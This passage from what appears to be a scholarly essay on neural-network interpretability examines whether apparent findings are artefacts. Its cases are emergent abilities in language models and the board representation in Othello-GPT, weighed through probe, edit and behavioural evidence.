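Researchers have since extended the random-network comparison beyond images. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. They reported that features from random and trained models got similar scores on automated measures of interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, treats this as a general problem. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent signs of social thinking in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues point to similar false findings with saliency maps, probes and even causal methods, and want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

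### Emergent abilities

The other case concerns how language models improve with size. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. This worried people interested in safety, since a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

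Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed an error theory in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the models improve smoothly and that researchers' scoring methods produce the jumps. Suppose a model's average error per token, measured by cross-entropy, falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows:

L(N) = (N/c)^(−α),

where c and α are positive constants. The probability of getting one token right is then roughly p = e^(−L), which also rises smoothly. But a scorer who demands an exact answer of K tokens gives credit only when all K are right, and the chance of that is about p^K. A scorer who counts wrong tokens instead gets about K(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For answers of ten tokens, the two scores look like this:

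| Chance of getting each token right | Exactly right answers | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that gets 0.1% of answers exactly right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so the test usually misses early progress.

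The theory predicts results that we wouldn't expect if the jumps in ability were real, and Schaeffer and colleagues tested several of these predictions. They gave multiplication and addition problems to models from the GPT-3 family. The jumps under exact scoring became smooth curves when they counted wrong tokens instead, and larger test sets showed that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under only two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the model ranks the correct multiple-choice option highest. When they rescored one family of models with a measure that uses the probabilities given to the options, the jumps disappeared.

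Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they defined a score that counted only images with an error below a cutoff, a sudden "ability" appeared. They got the same effect with networks that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly.

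Schaeffer and colleagues' argument comes close to meeting every requirement on the list. They specified an exact mechanism, made distinctive predictions and reproduced the apparent emergence in systems where the underlying improvement was known to be smooth. They claimed only that the emergent abilities reported so far were probably products of the analysis, and explicitly left open whether language models can have such abilities.

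Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, replied that people often care about exact answers, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. His reply is compatible with the mechanism. A smooth change in the chance of getting each token right can make a model go from useless to useful over a fairly narrow range of sizes. Explaining this jump in usefulness doesn't make it less real, and anyone planning for a dangerous ability may care about the jump more than the smooth change that produces it.

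Du and colleagues (2024) raised a more direct difficulty in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, rather than by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then rose, even with scoring methods that give partial credit. The choice of metric therefore can't explain these jumps the way it explains the ones in arithmetic.

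Luck in training may also produce jumps. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times with different random seeds. On some artificial tasks, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned the general solution and one of models that hadn't. The proportion that succeeded changed gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden breakthrough. On this account, the trend across sizes is smooth, but the difference between individual models that succeed and those that fail is real.

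Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation holds for many of the original examples but not for every sudden gain. That is a respectable result for an error theory, but it does not prove that abilities never appear abruptly.

### Does this ask too much?

A sceptic might object that nobody has to meet such a list before disbelieving something. If a man on television seems to bend a spoon with his mind, we can reasonably doubt it without knowing how he did it. The objection is right about doubt, but an error theorist goes further and says that the property isn't there. Three positions are easy to run together:

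| Position | What it asserts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding belief | The evidence doesn't settle the question | A reason to think the evidence is weaker than it looks |
| Denial | The property is absent | Evidence against the property |
| Dissolution | The property is absent, and this is how it came to seem present | Evidence against the property and a mechanism for the appearance |

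Probability theory makes the difference clearer. Let P be the claim that the property is present and E the appearance that led people to believe it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of P after E = odds of P before E × Pr(E | P) / Pr(E | not P).

If someone finds a mechanism that would make E just as likely without the property as with it, the fraction is 1, and we return to the odds we had before anyone saw E. If we thought then that the property had an even chance of existing, we should think so again. To lower the odds further, we need separate evidence against the property, such as a test that should have detected it and didn't.

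How likely the mechanism was to operate also matters. Suppose E is certain if the property is present. If the property is absent, there is a one in ten chance that the mechanism operates and produces E, and otherwise E doesn't occur. Then the fraction is 1/0.1 = 10, so E still favours the property by ten to one, even though the sceptic has described a possible way for it to mislead us. Even a sceptic who only wants to withhold belief therefore has to do a bit more than point out that an appearance could be deceptive.

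Frankish discusses an argument against consciousness that David Chalmers set out without endorsing it. According to the argument, if causes unconnected with a thing fully explain people's beliefs about it, as they might for God or UFOs, we have reason to discount those beliefs and regard the thing as illusory. Discounting the beliefs seems sound, but whether we should also regard the thing as illusory depends on how plausible it was to begin with. The UFO example makes this second step look easier than it is because most readers already doubted that UFOs exist.

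But we can sometimes deny that something exists before we can explain why it seems to. A thorough search of the mine would be good evidence against gnomes, even if we had no idea why the miners believed in them. Frankish argues for illusionism before having the mechanism, because he thinks felt qualities fit so badly with the rest of science that an illusion is the simpler hypothesis. Yudkowsky also accepts that someone can call a belief provably false while admitting that they can't yet show how the mind makes the mistake.

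Deciding who has the burden of proof doesn't settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls attempts to do this "slippery and indecisive", and separates two burdens that people often confuse. One falls on views that go against common intuition, and the other on views that are worse at explaining something. Intuition shouldn't count for much in a dispute about the inside of a neural network, because nobody has reliable intuitions about 512-dimensional vectors. But anyone who denies that a property is present still has to explain the measurements that made it seem present, at least as well as those who say it is there.

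## What did the probe-artefact hypothesis lack?

The strongest form of the probe-artefact hypothesis is at least specific about which claim is mistaken. On this view, the activations contain enough information to recover the board, but the network has not computed which discs flipped.

The probe-artefact hypothesis did badly on the other four requirements. But a very similar error theory succeeded against the 2022 paper's second claim, that the representation is nonlinear.

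### Could the probe have computed the flips?

The hypothesis proposed that a probe with one hidden layer calculates the flips. Nobody showed that a probe of the size Li and colleagues used could do this. A probe with a wide enough hidden layer could in principle, because such a layer can approximate almost any function.

There was good reason to doubt that the probe was computing the board itself. Each disc flip depends on earlier flips, but the units in the probe's hidden layer are all computed at once, so none can use another's result. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and its board representation is still getting more accurate at the sixth.

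By Garg's figures, the summary of the moves that ignores flips gets 80% of all squares right, including the empty ones, which are easy, but only 64% of the squares that hold a disc. The best nonlinear probe of 2022 got 98.3% of all squares right. Even if all its mistakes were about discs, it was right about roughly 97% of them. The two experiments used different test positions, but the probe would clearly have had to compute a great many flips to make up the difference.

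When Brodjian and colleagues gave a similar probe the moves directly, its hidden layer barely helped. That test doesn't require Othello-GPT, so a sceptic could have run it in 2022.

The hypothesis was also too vague about how the probe would replay the game. For example, Li and colleagues found that medium-sized probes were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for a while, but not too long. They suggest that the network takes time to register a change and later begins to lose that information. A probe that replayed the game might make the same pattern of mistakes or a different one, and we can't tell which without knowing how it would replay the game.

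### What the hypothesis left unexplained

The hypothesis explains why nonlinear probes did well on colours and linear ones did poorly. It also helps explain a smaller finding by Li and colleagues, who plotted the probe weights for each square as a point and joined the points for neighbouring squares. On the trained networks, the result looked somewhat like a board. But probes on the random network also produced a jumbled grid, so some of this shape probably comes from the moves and the labels, since neighbouring squares tend to be in related states. Taking the grid as proof of a board inside the network would therefore have been the kind of mistake the sceptics feared.

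The probe-artefact hypothesis has more difficulty explaining why probes are more accurate on the trained network than on a random one. If a probe with a single hidden layer can work out the board from the trained network's activations, the network had already done most of the computation, even if training only made the moves easier to read, as a defender could argue.

The hypothesis does not explain why edits made the network predict legal moves on boards that no legal game reaches. It also does not explain how the network chooses a legal move 99.99% of the time in ordinary play. Legality depends on who owns which discs, so a network that did not compute this would need some other way to choose legal moves.

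One merit of the hypothesis was its risky prediction that linear probes would fail however the discs were labelled. That prediction proved false when linear probes succeeded with the discs labelled "mine" and "theirs".

No one reproduced the appearance of a board in a network known to have none. The random network was the obvious place to try, and the nonlinear probe got about 26% of squares wrong there. Sutter and colleagues did produce this kind of artefact, on a task that involves comparing pairs of objects. Edits made through their flexible maps gave the predicted answer more than 80% of the time, even in networks with random weights. With linear maps, the first layer was easier to match to the algorithm than later ones, but with more powerful maps this difference disappeared. The 2022 probes on Othello-GPT, by contrast, did poorly on random weights, and their accuracy varied a good deal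 from layer to layer.

### The claim that did dissolve

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". According to the recoding account, however, the network stores ownership in a linear form, and the nonlinearity came from probing for colour. Nanda wrote that the result had "dissolved the mystery" of whether the representation was linear.

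The two error theories start from the same results on the same network, that linear probes failed on colours and nonlinear probes succeeded. According to both, the nonlinear probes' hidden layer did some computing that the researchers had credited to the network, but the theories differ over what it computed.

| Requirement | The probe computed the board | The probe converted ownership into colour |
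|---|---|---|
| What is absent | A board worked out by the network | Any need for a nonlinear probe to read the board |
| Mechanism | The probe calculates flips, which nobody demonstrated | The probe multiplies ownership by turn, which takes two hidden units per square |
| Evidence covered | The colour probes' results | The colour probes' results, the random network and the edits |
| Distinctive prediction | Linear probes fail under any labelling, which was false | Linear probes succeed on mine and theirs, which was true |
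| Reproduction | High accuracy did not appear on a random network | Changing the labels makes the apparent nonlinearity come and go |

The recoding account meets the last requirement especially well. Without changing the network, a researcher can swap the labels "mine" and "theirs" on alternate moves, which turns them into black and white. A linear probe's accuracy then falls from 99.6% to about 75%, and recovers when the labels are swapped back. The same effect would appear in an artificial set of vectors that stored ownership and turn along two separate directions. By the parity argument, a linear probe could do no better than chance on a disc's colour, while a small nonlinear probe would get every disc right. The probes would make the code look nonlinear even though the researcher had built it to be linear.

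The account is also consistent with the successful edits. If the network stores who owns each disc, and the nonlinear probe decodes colour from this, then changing the activations until the probe outputs a new colour can change the stored owner. The network should then predict moves for the altered board, as it did.

The evidence for the recoding account is still indirect, because no one seems to have looked inside a 2022 probe and found the multiplication. One test would be to train colour probes with two, four and eight hidden units per square. If the account is right, accuracy should level off early. Li and colleagues found that more hidden units gave higher accuracy, but this doesn't necessarily count against the account. Gradient descent often fails to find the smallest solution, so a probe may need more units in practice than the algebra requires.

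Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the 2022 paper, but whether they do depends on exactly what the paper claimed. The network does lack a simple linear code for colour, as the paper reported, but it doesn't follow that the network lacks a linear code for the board. The recoding account refutes only that inference, and on this account the network still represents the board.

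The sceptics were partly right, because the nonlinear probe did compute something that the researchers had attributed to the network. But it only had to combine each square's ownership with whose turn it is, which is the same for all 64 squares. It did not have to work out the flips, which are different for every square and depend on the whole game so far.

### When is a world model learned?

The artefact hypothesis would have been much stronger if someone had found an equally simple probe that recovered the board from the moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) turn this idea into a formal condition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. All three had worked on the 2022 Othello paper, so they weren't neutral judges of it, but a sceptic should welcome the condition.

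They split a network's computation at some layer. The first part, f₁, turns the input X into activations Z, and the second part, f₂, turns Z into the output Y. A world W produces the input through an observation function α. The network contains a world model M if there are two simple functions, g from Z to M and φ₁ from W to M, such that

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

where ∘ means applying one function after another, from right to left. For Othello-GPT, W is the game, X is the list of moves, M is the state of the 64 squares, and g is the probe. The equation means that reading the board from the activations gives the same answer as looking at the real board. In practice, an approximate match is enough.

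Without the word "simple", the definition would be empty, because g could be a program that computed the board itself. The researchers have to decide in advance which functions count as simple. They might allow only linear functions, or single neurons, or small networks with one hidden layer. Under the last option, the 2022 nonlinear probe could qualify.

They call a world model "learned" only if no function h of comparable simplicity computes g ∘ f₁ directly from the raw input. If such a function exists, the network may only have passed along information already in the data.

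Their main example concerns word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Directions among these lists can capture relationships such as that between a country and its capital. Simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear version of these relationships, so the training method need not have discovered geography. The researchers point out that the paper introducing GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, included baselines made by linearly compressing such counts, and that these came remarkably close to GloVe itself.

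Raw counts, however, have so many dimensions that some linear function of them will fit almost any modest set of facts. The counts are interesting only because the structure remains when researchers keep just the few directions along which the counts vary most.

Another of their examples is closer to Othello. Suppose a system's state consists of n numbers, but an observer can record only one number at each moment. By Takens's theorem, 2n + 1 successive observations are enough, under mild conditions, to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. A network trained on these observations might seem to have discovered the hidden system even though a short stretch of its input already contained the copy. Othello moves also determine the hidden state, but through a long chain of flips, so placing the moves side by side doesn't produce a board.

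Othello-GPT's board meets the "learned" condition well in the later layers. In Brodjian and colleagues' experiment, both linear and nonlinear probes did much worse when given only the moves than when given the trained network's activations. But a linear probe on the moves may do about as well as one on the first layer, so the board read from that layer may not count as learned.

Differences in input size complicate comparisons between probes. If we write each of 59 moves as a row of 60 zeros and ones, a game takes 3,540 numbers, compared with 512 activations. A linear probe on the moves would then have more weights to adjust and might fit some things more easily. When the sizes differ greatly, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and checking whether a probe still works. The random copy of Othello-GPT provides this check, but it also makes the moves harder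 to read, so it shouldn't replace the direct comparison.

### A case where the input was enough

This kind of error theory can work. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predicted the locations of places from a language model's activations, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that more work is needed to show that the model learned this geography. Garg has since done a version of that work by predicting the locations from short sequences of letters in the place names.

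The results below use R², the share of variation in location that a method explains, where 1 is perfect. The two model columns show the published probe scores for a smaller and a larger version of Llama-2.

| Places | Spelling alone | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Spelling explains a surprising amount about where places around the world are, but the models' activations explain much more. In New York, spelling explains more than the smaller model's activations and nearly as much as the larger model's, because the names often contain boroughs or numbers that partly reveal the location. Gurnee and Tegmark's own tests had suggested this, since their New York probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training.

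This result removes the reason to believe that these probes had found a map of New York in the models, though it doesn't prove that the models have no such map. To make the same case about Othello-GPT, a sceptic would have had to show that a simple probe on the moves recovered the board about as well as one on the activations.

### Is the board emergent and causal?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also ask whether a world model is "emergent", meaning that no simple function can recover it from the network's output. If researchers trained a network to report the state of the board, it would be unsurprising to find the board in its activations. Othello-GPT instead outputs a set of scores for moves, and many different boards allow the same moves, so the legal moves alone don't determine the board. But the scores contain more than a list of legal moves. Training a linear probe on the 60 scores would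 be the direct way to check whether a simple function can recover the board from them.

A world model is "causal" if it determines some aspect A of the output. With φ₂ as the function from the world model to that aspect, and h now as the function that picks out the aspect from the full output, the condition is

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g.

For example, one network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron influences the tone of the text but can't determine every character, so it is causal without being "causally complete".

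In Othello, a complete model is at least conceivable, because the board from the current player's point of view fully determines the legal moves. This is another advantage of the player-relative code over one that labels discs black or white, which leaves out whose turn it is.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also suggest testing causal claims on activations that no real input produces. The edits to unreachable boards come close to such a test, and they are strong evidence that the board representation is causal. Showing that it is causally complete is harder, because that would require ruling out every other influence on the network's predictions.

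They also allow for "local" world models, which work only for some inputs, and suspect that researchers can hope to find only these in a general-purpose system. Othello-GPT is a much simpler case because it deals only with Othello.

### Changing the rules to test the probe

Even if simple probes can't recover the state from the raw input, a network might store that input in a form that makes it easier for the probe to work out the state. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed an experiment to test this possibility.

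They trained a language model on 500,000 short programs for a robot on an 8×8 grid. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training example contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran, followed by the program. The model never received the grids in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

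As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard used probes to try to read from its activations the robot's position, its direction, and whether it was facing an obstacle. If a probe was accurate, the model might be keeping track of the robot, or it might only be storing the starting grids and the commands, with the probe computing where the robot went. Jin and Rinard call the second possibility the "syntactic record" hypothesis. It is the same idea as the claim that a probe computes the Othello board from stored moves.

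To test it, they kept the model's activations but changed what the commands meant. In one version, left and right swapped meanings. In the other, every command got a new meaning, so "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new results from the old activations. A probe should learn the new rules about as easily as the real ones if the activations held only the starting grids and the commands, but less easily if they held the robot's actual state.

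The scores below combine the accuracies for position, direction and obstacles.

| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Smaller nonlinear | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger nonlinear | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the new rules, which is evidence that the model represented at least some of the robot's real state. The method also detected a real probe artefact. About a fifth of the way through training, the model always wrote the same useless program of nine commands to pick up a marker. Probes still scored well because there was so little to predict, but they scored equally well with left and right swapped, which showed that the high score didn't reflect the model's understanding of the commands.

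The results for the trained model are not fully decisive. With left and right swapped, the linear probe loses 5.9 points, but the larger nonlinear probe loses only 1.7. That small drop could mean that the nonlinear probe is converting the robot's real path into its mirror image, or that it is working out the path from the commands. Jin and Rinard conclude only that the probe can't account for all of the result.

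The drop when all the commands change is larger but harder to interpret. Four of the five commands turn the robot under the new rules, compared with two under the real ones. This probably makes the robot's direction harder to follow, so some of the drop may come from the task itself.

The same method would suit Othello. A researcher could replay real lists of moves under a different rule, such as one where a move flips only the nearest disc in each outflanked line, and then train new probes on Othello-GPT's original activations. Probes that calculate flips from stored moves should learn this rule too. If the activations contain the real board, the new probes should do noticeably worse than probes trained on the real rule. To avoid the problem with the robot commands, the researcher should first train probes on the moves alone and check that the two rules are about equally hard to learn.

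Random labels couldn't do this job because, as Jin and Rinard point out, they destroy the structure that a probe would need to interpret.

### Was it only a caution?

A defender could object that this standard is unfair to the artefact hypothesis, because the researchers who raised it were mostly warning against overconfidence, and such a warning doesn't need a finished error theory. *Agentic Large Language Models*, for example, applies the warning to probing, not to the separate evidence from legal play and edits.

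In October 2022, anyone who had seen only the probe results had good reason to withhold judgement, because the linear probes' failure was puzzling and nobody had published the test on raw moves.

But this defence justifies only caution about the probes, not the claim that the network has no board representation. Readers should have given even that caution less weight once they reached the edits in the same paper.

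Nanda responded to the caution in about the right way. He accepted the evidence from the edits but kept looking for a simpler account of what the probe was doing, which led him to the linear code.

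## Which doubts about Othello-GPT's world model remain?

Since the linear edits of 2023, most doubts about Othello-GPT have concerned how it computes the board and how much a board representation amounts to, rather than whether it has one. Some of the disagreement comes from the term "world model", which can stand for at least four claims about a network:

- It represents the current state. This is the weak sense of the term, and *MetaOthello* uses it too.
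- It represents how the state changes. In reinforcement learning, a world model usually predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* also looks beyond the board, to the rules for updating it and for deciding which moves are legal.
- It behaves consistently with the state, so that two games which reach the same board allow the same continuations.
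- It builds on the state when it learns something new.

The probes and edits support the first claim. Most of the remaining doubts are about the other three.

### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager tried to work out how Othello-GPT computes the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board. They found something that looked more like a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each deal with a small part of the board, than the short general procedure a programmer would write for each step. They couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it hadn't.

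One of their examples is a neuron in the second layer. Roughly, if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This makes sense because whoever just played A4 is now the opponent, and may well have captured B4 and C4 with the help of a disc on D4. But the rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4. If the move captured discs along some other line, those two may still belong to the player about to move, and the neuron pushes the board representation the wrong way. Later layers correct the mistake. The researchers also saw the probe's reading of many squares swing back and forth between layers, as you would expect if the network adds up many unreliable clues.

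For the second step, they looked for neurons that detect board patterns. A pattern is an empty square followed by a line of opposing discs with one of the player's own discs at the far end, which makes a move to the empty square legal. They counted 1,036 such patterns. The corner A1, for example, has 18, because three lines run out from it and each can contain one to six opposing discs.

They treated each neuron as a detector that fires when its activation passes a threshold, and scored it with

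F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Here P is precision, the share of the neuron's firings that occur when the pattern is present. R is recall, the share of the pattern's occurrences in which the neuron fires. If a pattern occurs in 1,000 positions, and a neuron fires in 990 of them and in 10 other positions, then P, R and F1 are all 0.99. A neuron could cover several patterns as long as they all made the same move legal.

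In layers 4 to 6, counting from zero, such neurons matched 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99, and 90.6% with a score above 0.9. The true coverage may be higher. Counting patterns for all 64 squares gives the total of 1,036, but 76 of these are for the four centre squares, which are never empty. If none of the matches involved those squares, the neurons covered about 81% and 98% of the 960 patterns that can occur.

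Switching off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the relevant move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other squares. In the last layer, switching them off raised the move's probability by 15%. These last-layer neurons seem to suppress moves, perhaps because the network has to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves.

The researchers question whether the network has a general procedure, but their findings are compatible with a board representation. They used linear board probes throughout, and the pattern neurons respond to the states of particular squares. They also explain much of why the network could seem to have a general procedure, by offering a mechanism that could produce nearly perfect legal play without one and predicting which moves the network will handle worse when particular neurons are off.

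The term "heuristic" fits the A4 rule, which is sometimes wrong, better than it fits the pattern detectors. A move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present, so a full set of accurate detectors would be the legality rule written out case by case.

### Could a parallel network do it another way?

One reply to the study was that a fast parallel computation may never look like an algorithm when its parts are examined individually. In a circuit that adds two numbers in a few steps, each component does a simple logical operation, and none resembles the addition people learn at school. Similarly, a program can find legal moves by looping over the board and doing one local check after another. A machine that does all those checks at once needs a separate copy of the check for each place on the board, and it has no loop. On this view, the network has an algorithm if some short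 description generates all its local rules.

Another reply was that each flip depends on earlier ones, but a transformer can't start each update from the finished board of the move before. If the board for move 19 is complete only after the sixth layer, the computation for move 20 can't read it until the seventh layer, when the board for move 20 should already be complete. The model therefore has to work from half-finished information about earlier boards, and rules that are probably right are a natural way to use it.

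Nanda and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that updating the board recursively would take one layer per move, up to 60 in a game, and Othello-GPT has only eight. So if a world model has to compute each board from the previous board, Othello-GPT can't have one, however well it represents each position.

These replies explain why the network would need many local rules, but they don't show that a short description generates the rules it has. Showing that requires studying far more neurons. Singh, Wen and colleagues, including Karvonen and Rager, made a start in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

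The remaining neurons may do something less rule-like, or they may follow rules with too many conditions for the decision trees to capture. A pattern with three opposing discs already involves five conditions. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to another, and describe these circuits as explicitly not rule-based. This is some evidence that the model uses more than a bag of local rules.

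They then tested whether the rules they had found affected the network's predictions. For each square, they switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Outside the central sixteen squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The neurons do contribute as their rules predict, but in most cases the network still gave the move a fair amount of probability without them. The team concludes that it has not found all the mechanisms involved.

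### Legal moves before the full board

If Othello-GPT always worked out the board first and the legal moves second, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their linear probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's highest-scoring moves were exactly the legal ones. To get scores from a middle layer, they applied the network's final conversion step there.

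From about move 30, the network often predicted the legal moves correctly before it represented the board correctly, and this became more common as the game went on. The network may not have needed every square, so the researchers tried looser standards, such as requiring only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. Even by these standards, the network often got the moves right first.

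Simpler shortcuts may work late in the game. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network might combine "empty" with something like "surrounded by my discs" to predict legal moves. The 2024 study also found neurons that respond mainly to the move number, which the network might use too. The move number alone is a useful clue because a corner is never legal in the first few moves but often is near the end.

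The network therefore probably doesn't rely on its board representation alone, but it does still use it, since editing the representation changed the predicted moves even late in the game. It may run several circuits in parallel, or compute a rough prediction with shortcuts and refine it using the board. The finding counts against the claim that the board representation fully determines the predictions, which is stronger than the claim that the network represents the board and uses it. If the network does use shortcuts, the stronger claim is wrong, but the shortcuts are so far a guess, and nobody has traced the circuit.

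The probes also become less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether shortcuts make an accurate board unnecessary or compensate for an inaccurate one. The predictions get somewhat worse too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability on illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The network's top choice was still legal in 99.94% of the positions that Garg tested, though that figure drops to 98.67% after a player has had to pass. The transcript doesn't mark passes, so a break in the usual alternation of turns can be detected only from the position.

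### Judging a world model by its behaviour

Other critics examine only the network's outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that predicting legal next moves is a poor test of whether a network has recovered the underlying world. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that keeps no record of the board and gives every column the same probability will predict legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

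This explains how one kind of evidence could mislead, because it makes a system that plainly lacks a world model appear to have one. That appearance is much harder to produce in Othello, where an untrained copy of the network chose illegal moves 93% of the time.

The researchers propose two tests that look further ahead. If two games lead to the same board, a network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, and a continuation is legal on only one of them, the network should accept it after that game and reject it after the other. The researchers counted a move as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%. They sampled 30 continuations at a time, and in the same-board test a single mismatch meant failure.

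They ran these tests on the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had released:

| Network | Same board: continuations match | Different boards: share of the network's distinctions that are real | Different boards: share of real distinctions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

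Othello-GPT trained on random games easily passes the paper's tests, making it an exception to the paper's general conclusion that generative models are less coherent than they look.

The championship network's result of zero may exaggerate its problems. The network learned to predict what strong players do, so it should give many legal but bad moves a probability near the 1% threshold. A small difference between two openings can then push a move across it. In the random games, each move in a position with ten legal moves has a probability of about 10%, far above the threshold.

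A second experiment avoids this problem by checking only whether the moves are legal. While a network played out a game, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced its choice with another legal move. Without replacements, both networks completed 100% of games legally. With a 10% chance of a random replacement at each turn, the network trained on random games completed 97% of games legally, but the one trained on championship games completed only 5%.

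The collapse is less surprising than it looks, because the championship network was already known to be unreliable. Its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time on held-out human games. If those errors were independent, only about 4% of 60-move games would be free of them. The perfect score without replacements is more surprising, and probably arises because the network's own top choices keep it in positions like those it was trained on.

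Vafa and colleagues write that the two networks perform similarly on the older tests. Cao and colleagues infer from this that legal play and board decoding can both be nearly perfect in a network that has probably memorised statistics. But the best nonlinear probes of 2022 had already found a difference between the networks, with error rates of 9.4% on the championship network and 1.7% on the other. The behavioural tests show that the championship network lacks a consistent model of the game, which fits a patchy board representation rather than none.

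### What a network learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder standard in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They argue that a network that has learned a world model should use it to generalise when learning a new task from a few examples, much as Newton's laws let scientists go beyond predicting orbits.

The researchers trained their own twelve-layer transformer and four networks of other designs on 20 million games, and didn't test Li and colleagues' network. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and looked at the networks' answers for other move sequences. Sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer, while those that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Each of these two criteria has its own score, and a perfect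 score is 1.

Earlier training on Othello didn't help the transformer. Its same-board score was 0.71 without that training and 0.70 with it, and its different-board score fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The other four networks improved on the same-board score but got worse on the different-board score.

The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves, because different boards can allow the same moves. The results support this. The transformer's different-board score was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. They also trained a network to output the whole board. Even when it got some squares wrong, its board often had the right legal moves.

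This seriously challenges the idea that predicting moves gives a network a general understanding of Othello, but the test penalises a network that represents the board square by square. If such a network learns that one board has the label 1, it will give a similar answer for a board that differs on only a few squares. The test counts this as a failure, because the labels of similar boards are unrelated. The same-board score is harder to explain this way, though the activations also contain information about the order of the moves, and the network may have learned to use it during the extra training.

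The results differed when the researchers trained the networks on more natural tasks, which were to predict which colour had more discs, which half of the board, top or bottom, had more black discs, and whether black had more discs along the edges.

| Task | Transformer without Othello training | Transformer with Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Top half or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
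| Edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

All three answers depend on the board, so something the transformer had learned from predicting moves carried over to questions about it.

Vafa and colleagues also say that networks with better scores on the random-label test did better on these tasks. They combined the two scores into a ratio, the same-board score divided by one minus the different-board score, and reported its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. But the correlations calculated from their published scores for the ten networks, five with Othello training and five without, match those figures in size and are negative. Networks with better ratios tended to do worse on the tasks, largely because one untrained network had an extreme ratio. The link between the test and useful learning is therefore much less secure than the paper suggests.

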